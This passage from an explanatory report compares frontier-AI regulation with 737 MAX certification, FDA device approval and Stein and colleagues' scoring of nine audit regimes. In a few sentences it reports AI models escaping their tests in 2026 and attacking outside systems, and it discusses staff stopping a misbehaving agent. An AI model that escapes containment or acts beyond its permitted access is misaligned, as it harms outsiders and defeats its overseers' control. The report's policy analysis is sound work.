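| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
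| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The last figure goes back to the British regulators who certified Concorde. In the 1960s they estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They wanted Concorde to do better than that, so all its system faults together had to cause less than one accident in 10 million hours. To avoid adding up every possible fault, they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 potentially catastrophic ones and gave each an equal share:

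10^−6 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10^−9

In a fleet of 1,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year, a failure with a probability of one in a billion per hour would happen about once in 333 years. If the design had 100 such failures, all exactly at the limit, one of them would happen about every three years. The FAA says the figures are not targets for the accident rate.

Like nuclear engineers, aircraft makers calculate such small probabilities from the failure rates of parts. But the FAA also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer thinks that failure is, and it counts failures with a common cause as a single failure.

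The severity of a failure also depends on how the pilots respond. Manufacturers may assume that the crew will deal with a failure if doing so requires no exceptional skill or strength. A failure that pilots can correct in time then counts as less severe, so the manufacturer can accept a higher probability of it and may not need a backup. If pilots respond more slowly than the manufacturer assumed, the failure has been rated less severe than it is, and the aircraft may lack a protection it needs.

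### Why manufacturers check their own work

The FAA's predecessor began appointing private individuals to help with certification in the 1940s. In the 1950s the aircraft industry grew faster than the agency, which started delegating work to companies, according to the FAA's 2005 rule, *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program*. Under the programme created by the rule, a manufacturer sets up a separate unit whose members test equipment, inspect aircraft and judge whether designs comply. The company pays them, but they answer to the FAA for this work, the law firm Adams and Reese explains. The FAA reviews their findings and decides whether to issue the type certificate.

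Manufacturers do more than 90% of certification work on new aircraft and parts, according to a GAO report cited in AVweb's *FAA Doesnt Do Most Aircraft Certification Work*. The figure covers both routine and difficult findings, so it does not show who makes the most important judgements. The FAA would struggle to do all the work itself, since it has roughly 400 certification engineers while Boeing has more than 40,000 engineers, according to *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on the blog View from the Wing. The people who designed a system also usually know the most about how it might fail.

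The FAA still needs enough people to check the delegates. In 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general warned in *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* that the agency had no comprehensive way to work out how many it needed. The unions PASS, NATCA and AFSCME, which represent FAA staff, later objected to a plan to cut direct involvement in projects from about 40% to 15% of certification resources, as they describe in *Aircraft Certification “Transformation”* (2019).

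### What the MCAS software did

The Boeing 737 was first certified in 1967. The MAX was the twelfth new version, and Boeing wanted it on sale quickly to compete with the Airbus A320neo. Its engines were larger than those of the previous 737 and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down automatically by moving the *horizontal stabiliser*, a surface on the tail.

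MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The MAX had two such sensors, but the software used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS would push the nose down, and could do so again after the pilots pulled it back up.

Much of what is known about the software's approval comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigative report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The staff drew on about 600,000 pages of records and on interviews with Boeing and FAA employees.

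In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and described the result as catastrophic. FAA guidance assumes that pilots react within four seconds. Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the agency.

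Boeing also had a financial reason to make MCAS seem unimportant. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA made pilots of the older 737 train in a simulator before flying the MAX. Across Southwest's orders and options, that could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. In 2013 Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might lead to more certification work and training. One of the FAA's representatives at the company agreed.

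In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speeds, but did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

Some of Boeing's staff saw the danger. One representative asked in 2015 whether a single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS, and another raised a similar concern after a test flight in 2016. Their colleagues did not act on the warnings, and the FAA did not hear of the 2016 concern. Michael Teal, the chief engineer who approved the redesign, later told investigators he had not known that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had reacted so slowly. Better reporting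 by the delegates would have helped the FAA, but Boeing had also failed to pool what its staff knew.

### Two crashes and the inquiries

The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive but let the MAX keep flying. On 10 March 2019 the same kind of failure brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 six minutes after take-off, killing 157. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

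The committee's figures imply that Boeing had delivered at most about 250 MAX aircraft by the first crash. Even if all of them had flown day and night since the model entered service 17 months earlier, they would have logged only about 3 million hours. If the software had met the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, the chance of such a crash by then would have been about 0.3%.

Some critics blamed the airlines and pilots. Investigators rejected photographs said to show the sensor repair on the Lion Air aircraft because they showed a different aircraft. The day before the crash, another crew had survived the same fault on that aircraft by cutting power to the stabiliser, but their log did not mention the switches they had used. They also had help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, so their escape is weak evidence that an ordinary crew of two could have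 coped.

The official inquiries disagreed more about how much to blame the rules than about the facts. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. It also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the FAA's guidance did not adequately address new technology in existing models. The House committee blamed Boeing's secrecy and "grossly insufficient oversight", but it also accepted that some failures to inform the FAA had not broken any rule.

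In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the Boeing delegates who replied said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. FAA managers also overruled their specialists in Boeing's favour, including on lightning protection for the 787. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilot reactions while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could return to service. The grounding ended in November 2020.

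### The reforms and the door plug

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It allows the FAA to impose larger penalties on manufacturers that put undue pressure on delegates, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The act also required an expert review of Boeing's safety culture. The FAA's 2024 guidance, which partly implements the act, calls for clear documentation of how systems can fail and how quickly pilots respond.

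In January 2024, before the panel had reported, a plug covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The FAA limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month, according to Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787* (2026). The agency later sought $3.1 million in fines over the blowout and other alleged violations, Fortune (2025) reports.

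This time the fault lay in how Boeing had built the aircraft, not in the design. According to Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026), Boeing lost the right to issue airworthiness certificates because of the accident. The FAA (2026) instead dates the loss to 2019 for the MAX and 2022 for the 787. If the FAA's dates are right, its own inspectors were already signing off every new MAX when the panel blew out. Having government inspectors do the final check instead of Boeing's had not been enough to catch bad work earlier in production.

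Boeing had meanwhile kept other delegated powers, and in May 2025 the FAA renewed its authorisation for three years. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks. After eight months in which the two made similar findings about production quality, the FAA let Boeing issue the certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026. The FAA had weaker evidence for an attempt to restore these powers in 2023. According to View from the Wing, that attempt relied on only three inspections for the 787. But Boeing presumably knew whose week it was, and the 2025–26 comparison covered finished aircraft, so it cannot show whether the delegates would now report a problem like MCAS.

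### Delegation and frontier models

Like the FAA, governments that want to examine frontier models have a reason to delegate, because most of the experts work for the developers. The MAX shows that an agency that sees only the company's conclusions may not know which questions to ask, and can lose the skill to check the answers as its own staff do less of the work. An AI regulator could require raw test results, including failures, and repeat a sample of the tests itself. It could also use the FAA's method of alternating with the company and comparing what each finds, ideally without telling the company in advance which tests it will repeat.

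Updates to an AI model create a problem like the one with the MAX. Under the FAA's guidance, the assessment of a modified aircraft can range from a new demonstration of safety to a statement that the old analysis still applies. The EU's code of practice similarly exempts models from outside evaluation if they are no riskier than an earlier one. A developer could give an old model new tools, or weaken a safeguard, and describe the result as a minor update. As with MCAS, the regulator would need to examine what the change does before accepting that description.

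Developers also make assumptions about people. In a safety case, they might assume that staff will notice an alarm and stop a misbehaving AI agent in time. A regulator could ask for a test of how long staff actually take, and for a second safeguard in case they are too slow.

None of this makes delegation a mistake, because the FAA's safety record shows that a regulator can rely heavily on company staff without making flying dangerous. That record has historically been excellent, as HSToday notes, and manufacturers' employees have helped with certification for most of the agency's history. Pilot training, engines and accident investigation also improved, so the record does not show how much delegation contributed.

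AI regulators would start with fewer protections than aviation regulators have. Aircraft designs stay in service for decades, far longer than most AI models, so engineers can learn from millions of flights. After a crash, investigators independent of the manufacturer and the certifying agency examine the wreckage and flight recorders and publish what they find. After the AI hacking incidents of summer 2026, the European Commission had to ask the companies what had happened. Aviation regulators can also ground every aircraft of a type, whereas AI regulators cannot recall model weights that people have already downloaded.

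## Medical devices: evidence scaled to risk

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires far more evidence for a pacemaker than for a bandage, because a faulty pacemaker can kill. People propose copying its approval system for AI more often than any other. The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 medical devices that use AI, but by September 2026 none ran on a *large language model*, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude.

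### Three classes, three routes to market

Class I devices, such as bandages, pose little risk, and companies can sell most of them without an FDA review. Class II covers medium-risk products such as powered wheelchairs. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, can cause severe harm. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), only about 2% of medical software falls into Class III.

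Most Class II devices need *510(k) clearance*, which requires the maker to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions. This avoids repeating old trials, but the new product is only as well proven as the old one. DePuy's ASR XL metal hip reached American patients this way without a clinical trial. The company recalled it in 2010, after many patients needed a second operation.

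A low- or medium-risk device with no equivalent can take the *De Novo* route. The FDA assesses it and creates a new device type, which later products can cite as their equivalent. In September 2026, Powerful Medical (2026) announced a De Novo authorisation for Queen of Hearts, AI software that looks for signs of a heart attack in a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The company cites more than 20 published studies, including randomised trials. A competitor may now only need to show that its software is equivalent to Queen of Hearts.

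Class III devices generally need *premarket approval*. The maker has to prove with its own evidence, usually including clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective.

| Route | What the maker must show | FDA's target for its review | Standard fee, fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Equivalence to a device on sale | 90 days | $26,067 |
| De Novo | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness for a new, lower-risk type | 150 days | $173,782 |
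| Premarket approval | Safety and effectiveness, usually from clinical trials | 180 days, or 320 with an outside committee | $579,272 |

The targets leave out the time a company spends answering the FDA's questions, so the whole process usually takes longer.

### Who pays, and who reviews

The FDA's budget was about $8 billion in 2023, and around half of it came from mandatory company fees, the Ada Lovelace Institute reports. Like nuclear operators, device makers cannot take their fees to a more lenient American regulator.

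Fees did not protect the staff from political cuts. In February 2025 the Trump administration dismissed device reviewers, including specialists in AI, and within days asked some of them to return. That spring the health department announced 3,500 further job cuts at the FDA. It said it would spare reviewers and inspectors, but reviewers depend on the support staff who were leaving.

In the European Union, private notified bodies do much of this work. The maker of a medium- or high-risk device chooses one and pays it to examine the product's documents and the company's quality controls. Queen of Hearts was on sale in Europe well before the United States authorised it, and its maker says it detected over 120,000 heart attacks there in 2025. But the French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland,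 certified its quality system. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, and the EU later tightened its supervision of notified bodies.

### Software that changes after approval

A company that retrains its AI software normally has to apply to the FDA again if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

A company can include a *predetermined change control plan* in its original application, which describes future changes to the device, explains how the company will test them and assesses their risks. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, as Ballard Spahr's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* explains. The FDA accepted its first plans as early as 2020, years before Congress authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*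 (2026).

Suppose a company sells software that finds possible strokes on brain scans. Its plan lets it retrain the software for another manufacturer's scanners, provided the new version finds at least 90% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans and raises a false alarm on at most 10% of the healthy ones. The company can release a version that finds 93% and raises false alarms on 8%, but not one that finds only 88%. To have the software look for brain tumours too, the company needs a new application, however well the software does, because that is a new intended use.

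An AI regulator could use such plans to settle what counts as a minor update before the developer makes it. This would make it harder for a developer to present a major change as a small one, as Boeing did with MCAS. But the stroke company knows what its software is for and which mistakes matter, while the developer of a frontier model often does not know what the next round of training will enable the model to do. A frontier developer could therefore write a plan for a new safeguard more easily than for a new model.

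### Over 1,600 AI devices, none of them generative

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries on 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, a software vendor. The FDA warns that the list is incomplete. About three-quarters of the devices authorised by the end of 2025 were for radiology. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found that 96% of the 1,247 devices on an earlier version of the list were cleared through the 510(k) process. The FDA therefore has long experience with AI, but mostly with narrow tools that resemble older ones.

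*Generative* AI, which produces text or images, is harder to assess. In 2026 the FDA gave "breakthrough" status to at least two generative tools that draft reports on chest X-rays, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. This status speeds development and review but does not allow a company to sell the product.

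#### The August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published its ideas for regulating such devices. It would judge risk by what the software does and what happens if the software is wrong. Software that explains a leaflet about diabetes would rank near the bottom of the scale, and software that adjusts a patient's insulin by itself near the top. Covington points out that the FDA has not explained how this scale relates to its three device classes.

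Evaluators have traditionally tested medical software extensively on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. The FDA concedes that for generative AI "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" for this (quoted in RAPS, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). It proposes to assess the software's competence instead, somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, with benchmarks as the exam. The maker would then confirm the results in conditions closer to real care, for instance through *shadow deployment*, in which the software processes real cases without affecting treatment. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, finds these methods reasonable but objects that the FDA does not explain how a company should set pass marks for software whose answers vary.

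The device maker would have to prove that the finished product works, even if another company developed the underlying model. That developer could give the FDA confidential information in a *master file*, much as a capsule maker can give the FDA its recipe without revealing it to customers. Filing would be voluntary and would not authorise the model for any medical use. If the developer declined, the device maker might have only black-box access to the most important part of its product. The device maker would also need a way to notice when the developer changed the model.

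The FDA asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Experience with drugs is a reason for caution. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. Lenz adds that the FDA's device centre has offered this kind of trade-off before but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

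None of this is policy yet, and the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that hundreds of comments had arrived by November. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance took years to follow.

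Patients are already using generative AI outside this process. In a pilot called TEMPO, the FDA does not enforce its approval requirement for selected digital devices. MedTech Dive reports that one participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent. The FDA does not oversee ordinary commercial chatbots, although nearly a quarter of the users in one study had used a language model for mental health support.

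### The case for an "FDA for AI"

In May 2023 the AI researcher Gary Marcus told a Senate hearing that his first priority was an FDA-like safety review before AI systems were widely deployed. Three years later, according to Lennett, some Trump administration officials called their own plans an "FDA for AI". The June 2026 order, however, ruled out using its framework to create mandatory licences.

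*Safe before sale*, one of the most detailed versions of the proposal, draws on interviews with 20 experts. It concludes that the most capable general-purpose models are at least as complex as Class III devices, more novel, and possibly as dangerous. It proposes that developers notify a regulator before large training runs. Before selling a model, they would have to prove at an *approval gate* that it was safe enough, with evidence from outside auditors. Companies that wanted to use the model in a high-risk field would have to pass a second gate. After release, developers would report incidents and near misses, and would have to restrict or withdraw a model that proved harmful.

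An approval gate would reverse the burden of proof. Anthropic would have had to justify releasing Fable 5 beforehand, whereas in June 2026 the Commerce Department had to find a reason to restrict it after launch. The Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledges that the cost could favour large companies and that regulators might rely too much on the industry's expertise.

#### When approval works

Carpenter and Ezell define *approval regulation* as required testing combined with a veto that depends on the results. The veto gives companies a reason to test more thoroughly, since a poor trial can keep a product off the market, and the trial data help the regulator make a better decision. Drug companies also earn much of their profit from new products, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge the next one.

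The Commerce Department had something close to a veto over Fable 5, but had not required any tests on which to base it. Adding a veto to an existing testing institute would not be enough either, according to Carpenter and Ezell, because approval depends on conditions that medicine largely meets and frontier AI does not:

| Condition | New drugs and devices | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator can define the product | A particular molecule or design | Further training or new tools can change what a model does |
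| The regulator knows the companies | A named sponsor submits each application | A few companies build the models, but many others modify and deploy them |
| Tests measure the main risks | Decades of data on harms such as liver damage | Some of the worst harms have never happened |
| The regulator can see the tests | Companies register trials and involve outside scientists | Developers can test in private |
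| Secret development is difficult | Doctors and insurers use recognised products | Large training runs are visible to computing providers, but developers can move abroad |

Some of these gaps have narrowed since 2024. The European Commission can now demand a developer's test results, and the British institute uses simulated networks to measure hacking ability fairly directly. The gap in risk measurement remains wide for harms such as loss of control, because nobody has a record of past cases to estimate a probability from.

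Approval before sale would also miss dangers that arise before a model is released. A drug that fails its trials can sit on a shelf without hurting anyone, but thieves can steal an unreleased model's weights, and in July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped during a test. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a developer should need approval to train a model or to run a large data centre.

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that frontier AI is not ready for approval regulation but could become so. American drug regulation developed slowly. The 1906 law let officials remove most drugs only after they had gone on sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and a requirement to prove that drugs work came in 1962. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable to approval but also recommends that governments lay the groundwork first. Waiting is risky, as Carpenter and Ezell admit, because regulators usually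 learn from accidents, and the first severe AI accident might be very hard to recover from.

### Approval for what use?

The hardest problem for an "FDA for AI" is that the FDA approves a product for an intended use. A chemotherapy drug can be poisonous and still deserve approval, because people with a particular cancer gain more from it than they lose. The regulator can compare benefit and harm in those patients, but a general-purpose model has no such group. People use it for homework, programming and medical research, and someone else may use it to attack a hospital's network.

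Medicine has a milder version of this problem, since American doctors may prescribe a drug for a purpose the FDA has not approved. But a trained professional makes that decision and can be sued for a bad one. Most chatbot users have no such professional between them and the model.

One solution is to approve applications without reviewing the underlying model. The AI Now Institute (2024), an American research organisation, argues that the FDA's method fits applications best and may be unworkable for the model itself. The FDA has likewise proposed to evaluate the finished device. This approach suits a tool that drafts X-ray reports, because radiologists can check the drafts against the scans. It does little to prevent cyberattacks, because criminals will not submit hacking applications for approval. It also leaves out general chatbots, which are applications with no specific intended use.

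A regulator could instead approve models by capability, checking whether a model can do certain dangerous things, such as break into a well-protected network unaided, and whether its safeguards prevent this. Listing a few dangers is much easier than listing every use, and testers can already measure some of those dangers. But the list would contain only dangers that somebody had thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before 2008, which did not include a bad enough fall in house prices.

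Capability tests also don't measure benefits. The skill that lets a model break into a network also helps defenders find the network's flaws, which is why Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to selected security organisations. A regulator that rejected every model with this skill would also keep it from defenders. If the regulator approved such a model only for defensive work by certain organisations, it would again be approving an intended use. That may work for a restricted model, whose developer knows its customers, but not for one that anyone can use.

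Approval by stage would work like drug trials, which start with a few volunteers and expand as evidence accumulates. A developer might need permission to train a model, then to use it internally, then to give it to selected partners, and finally to release it to the public. This is the only one of the three approaches that covers a model before anyone outside the company uses it.

But the evidence from each stage would be weaker than in medicine. If none of 3,000 trial patients has a certain side effect, the regulator can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about one in 1,000 similar patients. If 3,000 trusted partners use a model without incident, the regulator learns much less about what criminals will do with it, because criminals are not among the partners and will look for the model's weak points. An AI agent that escapes from a test can also harm people who never agreed to take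 part, whereas a drug trial mainly endangers its volunteers.

These approaches work better together, and *Safe before sale* already combines an approval gate for the model with another for high-risk uses. A regulator could test for known dangers at each stage and keep approval by intended use for fields such as medicine. Approving the model would mean that testers had found no unacceptable danger so far, a weaker finding than the FDA's judgement that a device is safe and effective for its purpose. This approval should probably expire after a fixed period, since new tools and attacks can make a model more dangerous even if its developer changes nothing.

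## How critical is frontier AI? A comparison with nine audit regimes

In 2024, Stein and colleagues examined whether frontier AI needs the same kind of scrutiny as reactors, airliners and medical devices. They scored nine audit regimes on features that seem to call for government auditors, then scored AI on the same features. Depending on the assumptions, AI ranked with company accounts or above nuclear plants. In 2026, models broke out of their tests and attacked outside systems, and OpenAI gave one of its models its highest risk rating for hacking. These events make AI's lowest scores hard to defend, but they don't show how much harm AI could do.

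### Nine regimes and seven factors

Eight of the nine cases are American, and the ninth is the EU's audits of large online platforms. Three of the American cases concern cybersecurity, at nuclear power plants, in power grids and at Defense Department contractors. The other five American cases are the certification of aircraft, the approval of medical software, the authorisation of radio devices, the audit of company accounts and the oversight of credit ratings. The nuclear case covers only defence against hackers, not the inspections and accident calculations that keep a reactor from melting down.

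Stein and colleagues rated each regime low (1), medium (2) or high (3) on seven factors. Most of these are hard to measure directly, so the researchers used stand-ins:

| Factor | Stand-in | Part of criticality? |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the risk | Length of the ISO standards, and the share still in development | Yes |
| Possible harm to outsiders | Impact and likelihood of a related accident in Britain's National Risk Register | Yes |
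| Cost of verification | How invasive the tests are, from checks on paper to experiments in real use | Yes |
| Sensitivity of information | Strictest secrecy rules that apply to the product | Yes |
| Market concentration | Herfindahl index | No |
| Scarcity of skills | Typical salary | No |
| Public concern | Number of Google News results, 2019 to 2024 | No |

A nuclear cybersecurity analyst, for example, earned about $122,000. That fell within the medium band of $110,000 to $150,000, so the nuclear regime scored 2 for scarcity of skills. The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares, and anything above 1,000 counted as high. For AI, the researchers assumed two companies with 25% of the market each and four with 12.5% each, which gives 1,875.

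Only the first four factors count toward criticality. The other three are more relevant to how many audits there will be and how easily a government could build up the staff to do them.

### What the scores add up to

The paper's summary lists four high and two medium scores for nuclear cybersecurity:

(4 × 3 + 2 × 2) / 6 ≈ 2.67

That leaves out a seventh score in the paper's detailed example, also medium, which lowers the average to 18/7, or 2.57. Nuclear cybersecurity still comes first among the nine.

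For AI, the researchers gave a range. The most worrying assumptions produce six high scores and one medium, and the least worrying produce five medium and two low:

(6 × 3 + 1 × 2) / 7 ≈ 2.86

(5 × 2 + 2 × 1) / 7 ≈ 1.71

The table recalculates every average from the individual scores:

| Regime | All seven factors | Criticality only |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 2.57 | 2.50 |
| Aviation | 2.43 | 2.50 |
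| Life sciences (medical software) | 2.29 | 2.25 |
| Large online platforms | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | 1.86 | 2.00 |
| Defence-contractor cybersecurity | 1.86 | 1.75 |
| Credit ratings | 1.57 | 1.50 |
| Telecoms (radio devices) | 1.43 | 1.75 |
| Company accounts | 1.43 | 1.50 |
| Advanced AI, 2024 | 1.71 to 2.86 | 1.50 to 3.00 |

On criticality alone, aviation and nuclear cybersecurity score the same, and AI's range of possible scores is wider than the gap between the highest and lowest of the nine regimes. Much of that range comes from possible harm to outsiders, because the researchers allowed AI to score either low or high on that factor. Whether someone scores AI near the top or the bottom will therefore depend on whether they already believe it could cause a catastrophe.

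Among the nine regimes, public bodies generally do more of the auditing where criticality and market concentration are high. They are most involved in nuclear cybersecurity, aviation and medical software. Private auditors do most of the auditing of radio devices and company accounts, where there are too many products or firms for officials to check them all.

### Who should audit what

Stein and colleagues turned this pattern into a three-step method for assigning an audit. A government first asks how critical the audit is. If the risk is serious or poorly understood, or the auditor will handle secrets, the auditor should be a public body or a specialist appointed by one. The government then asks who has the staff, skills and access, or could acquire them efficiently. Private firms have an advantage when there are many routine audits. Finally, the government picks the type of auditor that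 best fits both answers.

An auditor who can see a model's internals might, for example, search for ways to get the model to design a new cyberattack. The findings could help a criminal, the method is not standardised, and only a few companies make such models. The three steps therefore point to giving this work to government testers or specialists they appoint, perhaps in a joint team with senior staff from the developer. A review of the developer's risk-management documents requires access to fewer secrets and resembles work private auditors already do in other industries.

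The researchers therefore want public bodies to take part directly in grey-box and white-box tests for critical risks. Private auditors could do most governance and security audits and run standard benchmarks. Public bodies would accredit these auditors, set quality standards and penalise poor work.

This division may change as testing matures. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies in aviation and medicine learned from continued access to companies' information, wrote more standardised guidance and gradually passed work to private auditors. An AI institute could likewise start by running the difficult tests itself and hand over those that become routine. It would need to keep enough expertise to check the results, which the FAA struggled to do with the 737 MAX.

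### How many auditors a government needs

To estimate staffing, the researchers divided the number of government auditors in each industry by the industry's American revenue, then multiplied by the revenue of the American generative AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024. The FAA had about 1,822 people on relevant work, for an aircraft industry worth about $63 billion:

1,822 / 63 ≈ 28.9 auditors per $1 billion

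28.9 × 25 ≈ 723 auditors

The paper concluded that a jurisdiction such as the United States would need hundreds of auditors if AI is highly critical. By comparison, Britain's institute has more than 100 technical staff, the EU's two enforcement units have 72 people, and the American centre has less than a third of the British institute's staff.

AI revenue has grown quickly since 2024, and under this method the number of auditors grows in proportion. The table uses $100 billion and $200 billion as round figures for a larger industry:

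| Staffing rate borrowed from | Per $1 billion | At $25 billion | At $100 billion | At $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 66.7 | 1,667 | 6,667 | 13,333 |
| Aviation | 28.9 | 723 | 2,892 | 5,784 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | 13.6 | 340 | 1,358 | 2,716 |
| Medical devices | 6.5 | 164 | 654 | 1,308 |
| Credit ratings | 0.2 | 5 | 19 | 38 |

The result depends as much on the choice of industry as on revenue. The medical device rate gives fewer auditors at $200 billion in revenue than the nuclear rate does at $25 billion.

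Revenue is also a poor guide to the amount of audit work. If a developer doubles its sales of one model, auditors still have only one model to test. The nuclear rate is a further problem because it divides staff by the market for cybersecurity products at nuclear plants, not by the much larger revenue of the plants themselves. The paper's figures, 36 staff and a market of $0.36 billion, also give 100 auditors per $1 billion instead of 66.7.

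The paper's second estimate does not use revenue. The researchers asked experts how many people each part of an audit would take, and 11 replied, from AI companies, regulators, universities and non-profits. If AI proved highly critical, each of four kinds of model test would take 10 to 100 people a month: expert attempts to misuse the model, tests for dangerous abilities and tendencies, studies of how people use it, and studies of its effects on society. That makes 40 to 400 person-months per model, so an institute that examined 12 models a year would need 40 to 400 full-time testers. Only the upper part of this range supports the estimate of hundreds. This method is still better than the one based on revenue, because it starts from the tests an institute would run.

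### How far to trust the scores

Nine cases are too few for a statistical test, and Stein and colleagues do not claim that criticality causes governments to do more auditing. They also did not measure whether the audits worked. Aviation ranks second for public involvement, yet the FAA approved the 737 MAX, which then had two fatal crashes. The study does show where governments have chosen to audit, which is useful evidence of what they consider important.

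Some of the stand-ins are crude. The news search for aviation used the word "plane" and found 11.8 million results, while the search for "cyber security nuclear plant" supposedly found 43 million. Public concern about cyber security at nuclear plants is probably not nearly four times as high as concern about aircraft. The paper also describes public concern about AI as high in the main text but scores it as medium in the appendix.

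Other scores don't follow the paper's own rules. The researchers rated possible harm high for medical software, based on an accident involving dangerous goods, but low for online platforms, based on public disorder. Both scenarios had "limited" impact and a likelihood of 1 to 5%. If medical software also scored low for possible harm, its criticality would fall from 2.25 to 1.75, level with radio devices. Radio devices scored high for sensitive information because of export rules on avionics (the electronics in aircraft), a reason that looks copied from the aviation entry.

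Averaging is also a problem because it lets a low score on one factor cancel a high score on another. A product that could kill thousands of people is no less dangerous because its documents are public. The list of factors is therefore more useful than the precise scores. A government can use the list to decide what to find out before choosing an auditor, even if it cannot use it to show that AI is, say, 10% more critical than aviation.

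### Is a frontier model safety-critical?

Engineers use a simpler test for whether a system needs special care. Feakins and colleagues cite the computer scientist John Knight, who defined *safety-critical systems* as those whose failure could cause loss of life, significant property damage or damage to the environment. They think frontier AI meets this definition "in some deployment contexts". For example, a model might be safety-critical when a hospital lets it set drug doses, but not when someone uses it to name a cat.

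Whether auditors should examine the model or its uses depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes from particular uses, existing regulators can check AI where people use it, as the British government prefers. But if the model is dangerous wherever it runs, someone has to examine it before people start using it.

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for looking at how models are used. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, and the harm lies in the web page behind the link, which is not part of the model's input. A developer could prevent a model from writing phishing emails only by preventing it from writing emails. Similarly, someone who wants to make a biological weapon would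 mostly ask general questions about biology, and would still need a laboratory, materials and practical skill.

On this view, the best defences are outside the model, such as email filters and limits on access to dangerous materials. Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, including images of child abuse, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They also say their argument applies mainly to misuse and less strongly to accidents.

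They still want third parties to lead tests for hacking ability, because a developer that finds it may have to admit that it is releasing a model criminals can use, and so has a reason not to look hard. They would use the results as an early warning for the people who build defences, not as proof that a model is safe. Britain's cyber security agency uses findings from the country's AI institute in a similar way.

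O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use. The hard part is deciding where each measure belongs. Korzekwa had objected to the focus on uses for a different reason in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (2023). He complained that many policy proposals ignore the difficulties of safely *creating* powerful AI, which begin before there is a product to check.

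### Models that left their tests

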